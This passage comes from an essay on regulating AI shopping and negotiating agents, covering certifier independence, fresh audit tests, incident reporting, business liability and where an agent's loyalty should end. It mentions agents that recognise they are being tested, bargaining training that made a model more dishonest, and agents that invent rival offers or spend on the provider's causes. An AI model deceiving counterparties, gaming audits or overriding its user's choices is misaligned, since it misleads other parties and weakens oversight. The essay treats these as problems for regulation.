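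The draft AI AGENT Act would go further by letting the FTC recognise independent certifiers, which would publish standards and reassess agents periodically. A certified agent would count as complying with its duties unless someone showed otherwise. The Act would bar certifiers from getting most of their revenue from a single provider or platform. That rule is too weak, because a certifier paid equally by ten providers would get only 10% from each and still depend entirely on the industry. Funding certifiers through a levy on all providers, and having a regulator choose which certifier tests which provider, would avoid this.

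If the tests stay the same, providers can train their agents to pass them. One of the small models that Li and Shi trained failed about 10 percentage points more often on new cases than on those used in its development. Auditors therefore need new requests each time, preferably based on real shopping, and must allow for the possibility that a model recognises it is being tested. Genasci Smith and colleagues would also require providers to report serious incidents, such as unauthorised actions or financial damage, to the FTC, with shorter deadlines for worse incidents. This would catch conspicuous failures but not a steady overcharge of $2, which only repeated testing is likely to find.

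Audits matter more if a regulator can act on them. The CMA (2026), Britain's competition and consumer regulator, warns businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use breaks the law. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a business is as responsible for the agent as it would be for an employee, even when another company designed or supplies it. The guidance mainly covers agents that deal with a business's customers, but the same principle probably applies to a company that offers consumers a shopping agent, since those consumers are its customers.

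### Where loyalty should stop

A loyal agent may keep its user's secrets, but it shouldn't lie to protect them. An agent selling a used car can decline to give the owner's lowest price, but it should not invent a rival buyer or hide a defect that the law requires the owner to disclose. Riedl and Desai argue that an agent should be loyal except where loyalty would break the law. They add that it should disclose that it is an AI agent and whom it represents, so that the other side knows who is responsible for the deal. Restaurants, for example, lose money when bots book tables for resale and nobody turns up.

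The provider's own values should not decide what the agent buys. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that buys a record player from a more expensive shop because the shop campaigns against cruelty to animals. The user might approve, but did not choose to spend money on that cause. The agent should mention the campaign and let the user decide.

Training an agent to bargain hard can make it less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.7, whose training included business skills and resistance to hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and left it out for Claude Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The conflict may not be inevitable. Huang and colleagues checked samples of 500 replies from each of their models and found that at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, with similar rates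 before and after training. They excluded cases where the law requires disclosure, such as an earlier visa refusal on an immigration form, and suggest that separate software could enforce those rules.

An agent's honesty will sometimes cost its user money in a single deal, but it can also help the user. In the garage example, the mechanic would have gained from being believed but couldn't make a promise of honesty credible. If independent auditors regularly check that an agent doesn't invent offers, a car dealer has some reason to believe the agent when it says another dealer will sell for $19,000.
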